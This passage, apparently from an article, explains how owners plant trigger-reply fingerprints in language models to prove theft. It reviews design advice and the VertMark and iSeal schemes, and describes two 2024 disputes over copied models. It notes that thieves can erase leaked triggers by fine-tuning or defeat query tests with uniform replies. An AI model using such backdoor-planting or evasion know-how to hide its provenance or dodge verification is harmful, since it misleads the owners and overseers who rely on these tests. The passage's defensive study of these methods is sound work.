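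Nasery and colleagues recommend triggers that look like customers' questions, replies that don't stand out in the model's probabilities, a test that doesn't require exact repetition, and triggers that reveal nothing about one another. Newer schemes only partly follow this advice. *iSeal*, which came out two months later, compares answers by similarity, and *VertMark* has no secret reply at all. In *Construction-Driven Injection*, from July 2026, the judge still checks whether the answer begins with a fixed reply.

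The advice about independent triggers has some experimental support. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) tests what happens when a thief obtains half of the triggers and fine-tunes the model to forget them. The match rate on the leaked half eventually fell to zero. On the other half, it stayed at 70% or higher when the owner had spread the mark over four parts, and at 80% or higher when it was spread over eight. This supports Adi and colleagues' plan of revealing one portion per dispute.

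Russinovich and colleagues concede in the latest version of their paper that no query-based test can work if a thief makes the model answer every prompt with the same text, although no customer would pay for such a service.

### Two disputes over copied models

Nasery and colleagues cite two public cases from 2024 but report no planted trigger in either. In one, a Stanford team derived its model Llama3-V from a Chinese model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, without crediting it. Outsiders queried Llama3-V and publicly compared it with the original, and the team apologised and withdrew it. Nasery and colleagues call this evidence black-box fingerprinting, a term they also use for tests on models in which nobody has planted anything.

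The other case was Miqu (miqu-1-70b), which an anonymous user had leaked. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French company Mistral AI, later confirmed in a post that it was a model the company had shared privately with early customers.
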